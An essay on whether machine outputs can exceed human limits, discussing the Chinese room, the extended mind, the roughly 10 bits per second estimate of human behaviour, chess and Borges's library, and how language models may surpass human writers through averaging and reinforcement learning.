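The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the symbols. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

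This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. But suppose someone asks him in Chinese about his childhood, and the rules lead him to write about a happy one in Chengdu. Asked in English, he talks about Denver. The Chinese answers don't express his memories, and he doesn't know what they mean. His brain might be running two systems with different knowledge. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether the second system understands it, though the different answers don't prove that it does.

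If the Chinese room as a whole system understands Chinese, the answers belong to the system, and the man's part is much like that of a printer. If nothing in the room understands, any thought in the answers came from the people who wrote the rules. In either case, the man has written Chinese without telling anybody anything. The same goes for a clerk who runs a language model by hand.

### Tools and artificial limbs

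A crane driver can lift a twenty-tonne girder by pulling a lever. On Davidson's account, her action is the movement of her hand, and "lifting a girder" describes that movement by its effect. Anton Ford defends a view he calls materialism, on which an action can extend to whatever material a person intentionally changes, such as an apple that someone is peeling. Tschögl (2024), in *Three Fronts of Intentional Action*, objects that Ford explains why actions extend beyond the body but not where they end. If the girder is part of the driver's action, it is hard to say why the finished building isn't. Davidson's account may be wrong, but it sets a clear limit at the movement of the body.

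Kelley draws the line elsewhere, using the example of Ananya, who has lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke and controls it with a remote. The remote sets the speed, direction and path of a kick. Kelley argues that the kick is Ananya's own action, not merely an effect of pressing a button, because Ananya herself moves. The fall of London Bridge or the barking of her dog could never be her action in this sense, however much control she had over it. Kelley leaves open whether the movement of an artificial leg that isn't attached to anyone could count.

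Lifting girders is part of the human repertoire if we count what people can do with cranes, but not if we count only what they can do with their bodies. Either choice is reasonable. When comparing minds, though, it matters more who decides the details. A crane driver decides where the girder goes, just as a writer using a pencil decides what to write. But when a program turns a short request into an essay, the program determines most of the details.

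With 26 letters and a space, a request of 40 characters can take about 10⁵⁷ forms, while the number of strings as long as a 2,000-word essay has more than 17,000 digits. Most of those strings are gibberish, but even among the sensible ones, the request leaves much of the essay undetermined. The program's training, and perhaps some random numbers, determine the rest. If the user asks for ten drafts and picks the best, she adds only one more choice from ten, though rewriting it sentence by sentence would add many.

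In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) call work produced in this way "midtended" because it falls between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and processes that extend beyond the person. The term is useful, but it doesn't specify how much of a midtended essay is the user's own.

### The extended mind

Some tools may do more than carry out a person's thoughts. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that tools can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Imagining a shape turned 90 degrees takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about a third as long, so players often do that to see whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the imagined turn as thinking.

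Clark and Chalmers's main example is about memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. They say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They limit this claim to records like Otto's notebook, which he always carries, can consult easily and trusts without hesitation.

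The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in their argument. The first is that a device someone always carries, such as a calculator clipped to her clothes, may be part of the system she thinks with. The second, which Gertler finds more contentious, is that a person's beliefs can be outside her brain. The first claim matters more to a question about output, because if the calculator is part of the woman's mind, she can multiply eight-digit numbers in seconds, which removes one human rate limit.

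The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that a thing can affect a process, even constantly and reliably, without being part of it. A walker may depend on a map for every turn, but that doesn't make the map part of the walker's thinking. They add that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such agreement.

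Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never relied on connection alone. They care about the role the notebook plays, and few people would hesitate to call a device in Otto's skull part of his memory if it played the same role. This is a fair answer for a notebook, which only stores what Otto puts in it, but it is less convincing for a device that produces ideas. Suppose a weak chess player always wears an earpiece connected to a chess program and plays every move it suggests without hesitation. She meets the same conditions as Otto, but most people would say the program is playing. The fact that arbiters would disqualify her proves little, since examiners would also take away Otto's notebook.

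In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, Otto's notebook is full, so his nephew gives him a laptop with a program for searching his notes. The program finds only what Otto has recorded. But if a later version also wrote replies to his letters, the case for calling its output his would weaken with each sentence he hadn't thought of. Clark is more relaxed about such changes, arguing in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems, partly biological and partly not, is basic to human nature.

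### Machines and organisations

People also produce things together that none of them could produce alone. A choir can sing four notes at once, but an ordinary singer can't. We say that the pharaoh Khufu built the Great Pyramid, although he probably did none of the physical work himself. An organisation's output is still human, since people do all the work, but it isn't within one person's repertoire.

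A machine that makes its own choices is a harder case. If a team builds a program that proves a theorem no mathematician has managed to prove, Davidson's account gives the team a claim to the proof, because they wrote the program on purpose and the proof is an effect of what they did. They didn't foresee what the proof would be, but the account doesn't require foresight, since the man at the switch didn't foresee the burglar either.

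Davidson noticed, however, that if Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we don't say that Jones shot Clifford, though we may or may not say that Jones killed him. This is because another agent did the shooting. So it matters whether the program is more like the queen's poison or Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on agency describes two ways to decide. The first counts something as an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. A chess program easily meets this standard, because most people can best predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win. The second is stricter and requires the right kind of internal states, but philosophers disagree about what those are.

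Even if the program isn't an agent, it would be strange to give its builders full credit. If a strong chess program's moves were its builders' own, they would be among the best players in the world, but they usually lose to the program. Causing a mind to exist can't be enough to earn credit for its work either, since Gauss's parents didn't prove his theorems.

If a machine's outputs count as its builders' own, hardly any output is beyond humans. They can already produce the note of a dog whistle, and they will be able to produce whatever their future machines can. But this makes the claim almost empty, because no machine that people build would count as exceeding them, even if it were better at everything. If a machine's outputs don't count, many outputs are already beyond humans, either because of a range limit, as with very high notes, or a choice limit, as with a chess program's best moves.

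As a middle position, we could count what people do with tools that leave the choices to them. A person who wrote out a proof that a program had dictated would then get credit for writing it out, but not for finding it. This rule separates the two questions well, but some cases are unclear. For example, a mathematician might ask a program for one idea, see at once why it works and write the other forty pages herself.

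## Whether the limit is speed or choice

Machines can beat people both by producing more per second and by choosing better things to produce. The two are easy to confuse, because a faster mind also has more time to choose. For example, a mathematician can write out a forty-page proof in about a day if a program dictates it, but without the program she might never have found the proof.

### Ten bits per second

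In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Meister says in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that a typist could produce any of about a thousand strings in the next second.

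Possible actions are rarely all equally likely, so Zheng and Meister use the standard formula for the average information in an action:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible action and the sum runs over all of them. Tossing a fair coin gives 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47 bits, because the result is seldom a surprise.

The answer also depends on how finely one measures behaviour. Tracking a typist's fingers to the nearest micron would give a huge number of bits, nearly all of them irrelevant to the text. Zheng and Meister avoid this by choosing a specific task and counting only the differences that matter to it. Holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't change the letter, so they treat the extra millisecond as noise.

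An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Readers of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Most people are slower. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

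A typist's rate might be limited by how fast her fingers move, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take in the information before they act on it. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over seven seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. One memory champion learned the order of a 52-card deck, which has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits per second.

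Far more information reaches the senses than comes out as behaviour. Zheng and Meister calculate that each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. They put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million and say that nobody has explained it. They estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, so some of the reduction happens before the signal leaves the eye. Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite a lower estimate for the optic nerve, about 10 million, in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* Even at that rate, a million times more information enters the brain from one eye than comes out as behaviour.

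### What the figure counts

Some of Zheng and Meister's examples are well above 10 bits per second. People read at 28 to 45, and recordings of speech in 17 languages gave 39. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 for the sounds of speech but only about 13 for the words. Someone who has heard "good mor" can supply the rest, so the last few sounds add little. Zheng and Meister also think the true rate for speech is below 39, because that figure doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language.

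People may not process information at a single fixed rate. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, put people's capacity for selecting and prioritising information at only 3 to 4 bits per second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied continuous movements guided by sight and argue that people can follow the predictable part of what they see with almost no processing, so they only need to process surprises as they happen. Measured this way, the rate rose as the task became harder, whereas earlier studies of simple choices had found a constant rate.

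A more serious criticism is that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue this in a published comment, summarised by Xie and Alanwar, and say that unconscious control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

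In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates the data rate needed to describe a person's posture. (His company, Paradromics, makes brain implants, so he has an interest in high data rates.) He takes 14 major joints, allows each ten positions and records them ten times a second. Each position needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the total is 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This treats all ten positions as equally likely every time. But an elbow that is bent now will be almost as bent a tenth of a second later, so the true figure for such a coarse description must be lower.

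Meister accepts that the brain may process much more information unconsciously. He told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that he would like to find someone who had learned or responded much faster than expected in this way, but knows of no example. Because staying upright is also a task, this reply answers Sauerbrei less well than it answers people who think the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees. But the two sides agree about deliberate behaviour, which includes writing, conversation and moves in a game.

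### Whether an implant would help

Elon Musk founded Neuralink hoping that a fast connection between brains and computers would let people live in symbiosis with AI. He said that fingers are too slow, so "we have a bandwidth problem".

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. They argue that people take in information no faster than they put it out. If slow hands were the main obstacle, Cherry should have needed far less time to study his cube than to turn it, but the two times were similar. Zheng and Meister also suggest that people overrate the richness of their inner lives because being able to do any of a thousand things in the next second feels like being able to do them all at once. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering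 can get round the limit.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. All the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. But Jiang doubts that multiplying the number of electrodes would speed up communication by the same factor. A word may be active in someone's brain because she is reading it silently, or because it is one of several that she might say. She still has to choose a word and confirm that she means it. Jiang expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, then smaller ones.

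Implants are still slower than an advanced typist. Zheng and Meister cite one that decodes speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. Moving a cursor is slower. The man with motor neurone disease who regained speech through an implant averaged 2.9 bits per second when he used it to move a cursor and click, according to *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*.

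Angle replies that an implant may need to record a lot of data even if its user decides slowly, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. He also thinks people want more from an implant than the ability to make decisions. In a game he imagines, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss most of the fun.

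If an AI wrote a thousand essays, a person could pick one using ten bits of information, but the AI would have made nearly all the choices in it.

### Two gigabytes and a game of chess

Eighty years of 16 waking hours a day come to about 1.7 billion seconds. At 10 bits per second, a person's lifetime output is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or roughly 2 gigabytes, about the size of a high-definition film. Zheng and Meister similarly calculate that even someone who learned at 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

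Suppose that two lives are different if the people living them make at least one different choice that matters to what they are doing. The number of different lives is then about

2^(1.7 × 10^10)

The number of possible lives is finite, but it has about five billion digits. The number of people who have ever lived, roughly 100 billion, has twelve. Most of the possible lives are not gibberish, because the estimate of 10 bits per second already accounts for how predictable people are. An hour of typing at 1 bit per character, for example, is an hour of more or less normal English. Using 39 bits per second instead would make the number larger.

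An outstanding performance in chess needs little of this capacity. A player usually has around 30 legal moves, so picking one takes about 5 bits. Forty moves therefore take about 200 bits, which a person can output in about 20 seconds. At four characters per move, such as "g1f3" for a knight's first move, the player's side of the game can be written in 160 characters.

In recent world chess championship matches, each player has had two hours for the first forty moves. At 10 bits per second, a player could put out 72,000 bits in that time, which is 360 times the 200 bits needed to specify the moves. A game better than any human has played could be communicated just as easily, so players are limited only by their knowledge of which moves to choose.

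### The library of all texts

Every one of those better games already exists in the mathematical sense, as one of about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of forty choices. Jorge Luis Borges imagined something similar for books in his 1941 story "The Library of Babel". Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters per line, or about 1,312,000 characters in total. With an alphabet of 25 characters, including the space, there are about 25^1,312,000 possible books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. The library holds them all, including *Hamlet*, a *Hamlet* with one misprint and an enormous amount of nonsense.

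In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) explains how a visitor would find a particular book in a library of all possible books of a given length, shelved alphabetically. The first letter tells her which of 25 buildings to enter, the second which floor to go to, and so on. The directions to a book are therefore as long as the book itself, and following them is the same as typing it. Access to the library would bring a writer no closer to *Hamlet* than a keyboard does. Hutter remarks that a library of all possible books contains no information. A short instruction to print every string of that length describes the entire collection, and all the information is in the choice of a book.

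Finding something is easier when the searcher can tell that she is getting closer. A lock with forty dials, each with 32 positions, has as many combinations as the chess game. If the lock opens only when all forty dials are right, a thief may have to try about 10⁶⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, she needs at most 1,280 tries. Chess is somewhere between these two cases. Losing a queen for nothing is usually a sign of a bad move, but the effects of a subtler mistake may not show for twenty moves.

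The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt used the same idea to argue that superintelligent machines are unlikely. His "Library of Turing" contains every possible program of up to about 10²⁰ characters. He accepted that one of them is probably far more intelligent than any human, but pointed out that searching through them one by one is hopeless. Evolution found the human brain by gradual improvement, and he doubted that anyone knew how to improve programs in the same way. He thought machine learning was an unlikely way to do it.

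Häggström replied that the library must have useful structure, or nobody could write working programs. People can also take much larger steps than evolution. Later results have supported Häggström. Training a neural network is a search in which each step slightly reduces the network's errors, and systems trained this way have proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove.

### How thinking speed affects choice

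Slow thinking can itself cause poor choices. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible lines of play one at a time, although a player who could follow many at once would have a great advantage. If a grandmaster examines one position a second and a program examines ten million, the grandmaster would need more than 2,000 years to examine as many positions as the program does in two hours. On this account, the quality of a player's moves is limited partly by the speed of thinking that nobody else sees.

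Choice matters as well as speed, however. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess and used some concepts unfamiliar to human players, beat the leading program Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero did much more computing for each position, so its method still took a lot of computing, but it focused on more promising moves. Human players also improve with experience without thinking a thousand times faster.

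Hutter asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same responses, only faster. He leaves the question open, but says that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets less new information for each hour of thinking, so there may be a limit to how much the extra time helps. If the agent and its surroundings speed up together, its decisions stay the same.

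The video game StarCraft offers a way to test speed and choice separately. According to Zheng and Meister, programs may play against people in tournaments only if they slow down to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar played under a cap of this kind and still ranked above 99.8 per cent of the game's ranked human players, so it must have chosen its actions better than most of them did.

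### Answers from a table

A good choice can come from thinking done earlier. The conversation machine that Block imagined in 1981 looks up each reply in a table its programmers prepared in advance. Unlike Borges's library, the table links each remark to a sensible reply.

Programmers have built a table of this kind for chess endgames. It covers every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion in all, and records whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A program that consults it will never spoil a winning position. Another program computed the table in advance by working backwards from the final positions. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell whether they came from the table or from a brilliant player.

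A beginner, the table and the brilliant player can all make the same legal moves, so the range of possible outputs can't show which of them is intelligent. If Block is right that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, the quality of the moves can't show this either.

No real machine could store all the replies that Block's machine would need. An hour of typing at 10 bits per second can take about 2^36,000 forms, a number with more than 10,000 digits, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. But a real program that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything must work out its replies in some more compact way, whether or not that counts as thinking.

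### Where speed is the limit

The difficulty in chess is choosing a move, and a player who is told the best one can simply play it. In other tasks, exact instructions would not help because nobody could carry them out in time. The experimental X-29 aircraft, which first flew in 1984, was so unstable that its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. A pilot who knew every correction in advance still could not have made them all by hand.

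Ordinary driving comes closer to this limit than it seems to. In laboratory tests, people responding to lights that flash in random order manage about 5 bits per second. Choosing one of eight equally likely responses requires 3 bits, which takes 0.6 seconds at that rate. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 18 metres in that time. Zheng and Meister point out that engineers design roads for drivers who process 10 bits per second. Once no humans are driving, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people would be wise to keep off them.

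Some animals may also be faster than people at this sort of control. Flying insects are the obvious candidates, but the evidence is thin. Zheng and Meister analysed measurements of a tethered fly trying to turn with a moving scene and calculated a rate of only 0.62 bits per second. That figure covers just one kind of movement, and a fly in free flight may do better.

The other case is a task too large for one person. English Wikipedia has about five billion words, and someone typing 120 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 119 years to copy it. A thousand such typists could share the work and finish in about six weeks. They could not divide the corrections to the X-29 in the same way, because each correction depends on what the aircraft has just done. A long calculation is also hard to divide if every step uses the result of the last.

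### Minds with human limits on input and output

Hutter considers whether people are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power but input and output limits comparable to ours might be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible. He doubts that people are that close to the limit but cannot rule it out.

A limit on output would do little to keep such a machine near human level. At 10 bits per second, it could write about 576,000 characters of English in a 16-hour day, the length of a long novel. It could also play a perfect game of chess in a few minutes or explain an important new proof in a morning. People could read its writing as fast as it wrote, but they might not understand it.

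A limit on input could matter more, depending on the task. About 150 bits are enough to describe any chess position, so the machine could read it in 15 seconds. A weather forecast may use a million measurements. If each one carried 10 bits, the machine would need eleven and a half days to read them all, and they would be out of date by then.

### Tasks that leave little room for better choices

A machine with no such limits still could not forecast the weather very far ahead. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that people may be close to the best possible performance at a task either because it is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no amount of intelligence would help much.

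Their main examples of the second kind are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is worthless once the error has grown a thousandfold, it will be useful for about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten days, and a million times more precisely would add twenty. Quantum physics limits how precise any measurement can be, so better measurements can't extend the forecast indefinitely.

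Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Meteorologists often put the ultimate limit at around two weeks, so a superintelligent forecaster might gain only a few days. It could do better at predicting averages, such as how many storms to expect in a season, and it might find patterns that people have missed. In chess, by contrast, the rules are exact and both players can see the whole board, so a program can look far ahead without small measurement errors building up.

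Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Individual neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not others, and nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole.

But many tasks don't need a long forecast. Someone balancing a broomstick on her palm can't predict which way it will be leaning in a minute, but she keeps it upright by correcting each wobble as it starts. Quick reactions help her more than a better theory of how the broomstick moves would. A manipulator could similarly watch how the other person responds and adjust the next sentence.

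## Whether learning from human writing holds a machine to human level

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. In training, a model reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. The worry is that a model trained this way learns only to write what people would write. Even a perfect model would then make no better choices than the people it learned from.

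### Predicting and writing

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a person picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". She only has to multiply, but anyone who sees "8633" and has to predict the rest must factor it. Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, since 89 is the 24th prime. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no published method would let an ordinary computer factor the product within a human lifetime.

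A model that had learned only to expect a two-digit prime after "8633" might give each of the 21 two-digit primes a chance of about 5 per cent, while one that could factor the number would give 89 a chance of nearly 100 per cent. Training would therefore favour the model that can factor, even if none of the people who wrote such lists could do so.

Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A scientist can copy a result from an instrument, but a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. A model also needs detailed knowledge of a writer to predict the mistakes she makes without trying. It need not be prone to those mistakes itself, just as an actress who convincingly plays a bad speller may spell well.

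In a comment on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky imagined training a model on scientific papers published before 2010 and then asking it for papers from 2020. Another reader objected that new papers report facts that can't be deduced from earlier ones, such as the properties of a newly discovered bacterium. But people can sometimes predict such facts. Another comment pointed out that Darwin saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly inferred that a moth existed with a tongue long enough to feed from it.

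Some readers agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but not with his reasoning. One replied that brains also learn partly by predicting what they will sense next, and that this task has no upper limit either. The physicists who found the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict what an enormous detector would record. So an open-ended task doesn't distinguish language models from people, whose abilities do have limits.

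The same reader pointed out that a hard training objective doesn't show what a model learns. Lottery players would gain a lot by predicting the numbers, but nobody learns to do it. A model has limited capacity, and training may use it for common phrases and useful facts while leaving the model unable to factor 8633. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text can't lead to abilities that humans lack. His argument does refute that claim, but it doesn't show that any particular model will have such abilities.

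Even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes if it only continued their texts. To write better than its sources, a model has to use its predictions in some other way.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

One way a machine could surpass the people whose writing it learns from is by averaging out their mistakes. At a country fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The article Yudkowsky commented on uses this example to argue that a language model's limit is the wisdom of the whole crowd, which can be well above that of its individual members.

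In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess. They trained three small language models on games from the website Lichess, one using only players rated below 1000, one below 1300 and one below 1500. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. The models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players below 1500 did no better than the best of those players.

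The two successful models needed a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest choices. At temperature τ, a move with probability p gets the new probability

p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the possible moves. Suppose that 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other sixty make six different mistakes, with ten players making each. A model that copied them in proportion would play the best move 40 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises the figure to 73 per cent. Near zero, the model always plays the best move. In effect, the players vote.

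Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model can't beat its best teacher without such a step. If it copies all its teachers in proportion, its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. In the chess experiment, most of the benefit came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

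Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If all sixty players had chosen the same bad move, a low temperature would have made the model play it every time. This may be why the third model didn't outplay the people it learned from. The researchers found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group, and suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They also say their results are no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500, so these models were far weaker than the best human players.

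A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used invented facts about fictional people and places. It simulated 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts and got the rest wrong in their own ways. A model trained on the experts' simulated writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the wrong answers varied.

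They also describe how a model might combine what different people know. If one writer names the town where a woman was born and another says which country that town is in, the model could name her country of birth, though neither writer could. A person who read both texts could do this too. But people read too slowly to get through all the text a language model is trained on, so they might leave many such combinations for machines to find.

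### Learning from results

Averaging and combining still depend on what people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a system instead learns by trial and error from a reward for doing well. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer, but for many reasoning tasks a computer can set it by checking the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such rewards verifiable.

Games are the simplest case. A chess program can play against itself, and the rules determine who won. Training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Since the program plays itself, its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero became far stronger than any person this way, without studying human games.

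For a mathematics problem, a common method has the model write several solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then works out how much each try should count:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for that try, m is the average reward for all the tries at the problem, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they vary. If two tries out of eight succeed, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the successful tries score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful tries more likely and those in the failures less likely.

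Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy, and an approach no person would have thought of earns the same reward as a familiar one. The checker doesn't always need to know the answer in advance. For example, anyone can check that 8633 factors into 89 and 97 by multiplying them.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience to go far beyond people. (David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.) Existing human data can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more with a program that checks every step.

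Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation preserves people's errors. A machine trained 5,000 years ago to reason as people then did might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect machines will have to do the same.

This is a good argument against imitation alone, though it somewhat understates what prediction can teach. Human writing includes records of old experiments, and a good enough predictor might find a pattern in them that the experimenters missed. Still, Silver and Sutton's optimism about mathematics was justified, since AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026.

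### New abilities or sharper ones

Language models usually learn from text first and from results afterwards, and researchers disagree about what the later training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with this later training did much better than the originals on a single try, but that the originals often caught up when both had many tries (recounted in Qu, *Primitives and Paths*, 2026). This suggests that the later training mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already do.

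Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Training on results raised a small model's success rate on a single try from about 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. With 256 tries at each problem, the original model solved 61.6 per cent at least once and the trained model 61.4 per cent.

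They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. About 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, and these produced 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained one did, produced about a third of it. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", sometimes before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the original model worse, so the skill apparently lay in using it at the right time.

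The tie at 256 tries is weaker evidence than it looks. Every answer in this competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so if someone did no mathematics and made 256 different guesses, one of them would be correct about a quarter of the time.

A language model gives every string some probability, so it contains every proof in much the same sense as Borges's library does. Saying that a solution was "already in" the original model therefore tells us little. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million tries. If training raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will find the solution more than a third of the time. Even if we call this sharpening an old ability, it removes a choice limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that getting better at the separate steps lets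 a model build chains of reasoning it didn't have before.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give more direct evidence of new abilities in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They taught a small model rules for replacing groups of letters with a single letter, such as ae → c and bc → a. They then trained it to reduce long strings to one letter, rewarding it only for ending on the right letter. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the space allowed. Before the reward training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning bae straight into a.

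Another copy of the model learned only by imitating its own successful attempts. It improved quickly at first but then levelled off because it copied every step in those attempts, including invalid ones. Training that also uses failed attempts can discourage steps that appear mostly in them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with a larger language model that simplified logical expressions. The model correctly used a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required in seven cases out of nine. These shortcuts still depended on what the model had learned earlier. In the letter experiment, they never appeared reliably when the original training text contained too few reductions in a row.

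Training on results also requires some successes. If all eight tries at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every try scores zero and the model learns nothing. Qu shows this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any ten. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never solved a sequence that mixed the two in 64 tries at each test problem. Training on results did not improve two of them. The third, which had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems beforehand, improved to 48 per cent. One of the other two got 6 per cent right after studying 100 examples of mixed sequences, and training on results then raised this to 45 per cent.

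Worked solutions from a teacher can provide the missing successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary training on results reduced the share of problems that models could solve in 256 tries by an average of half a percentage point. When they also gave the models a few worked solutions from a teacher, the share rose by 9.8 points. But a teacher can only help with problems it can solve, so this method doesn't explain how the best model could go further.

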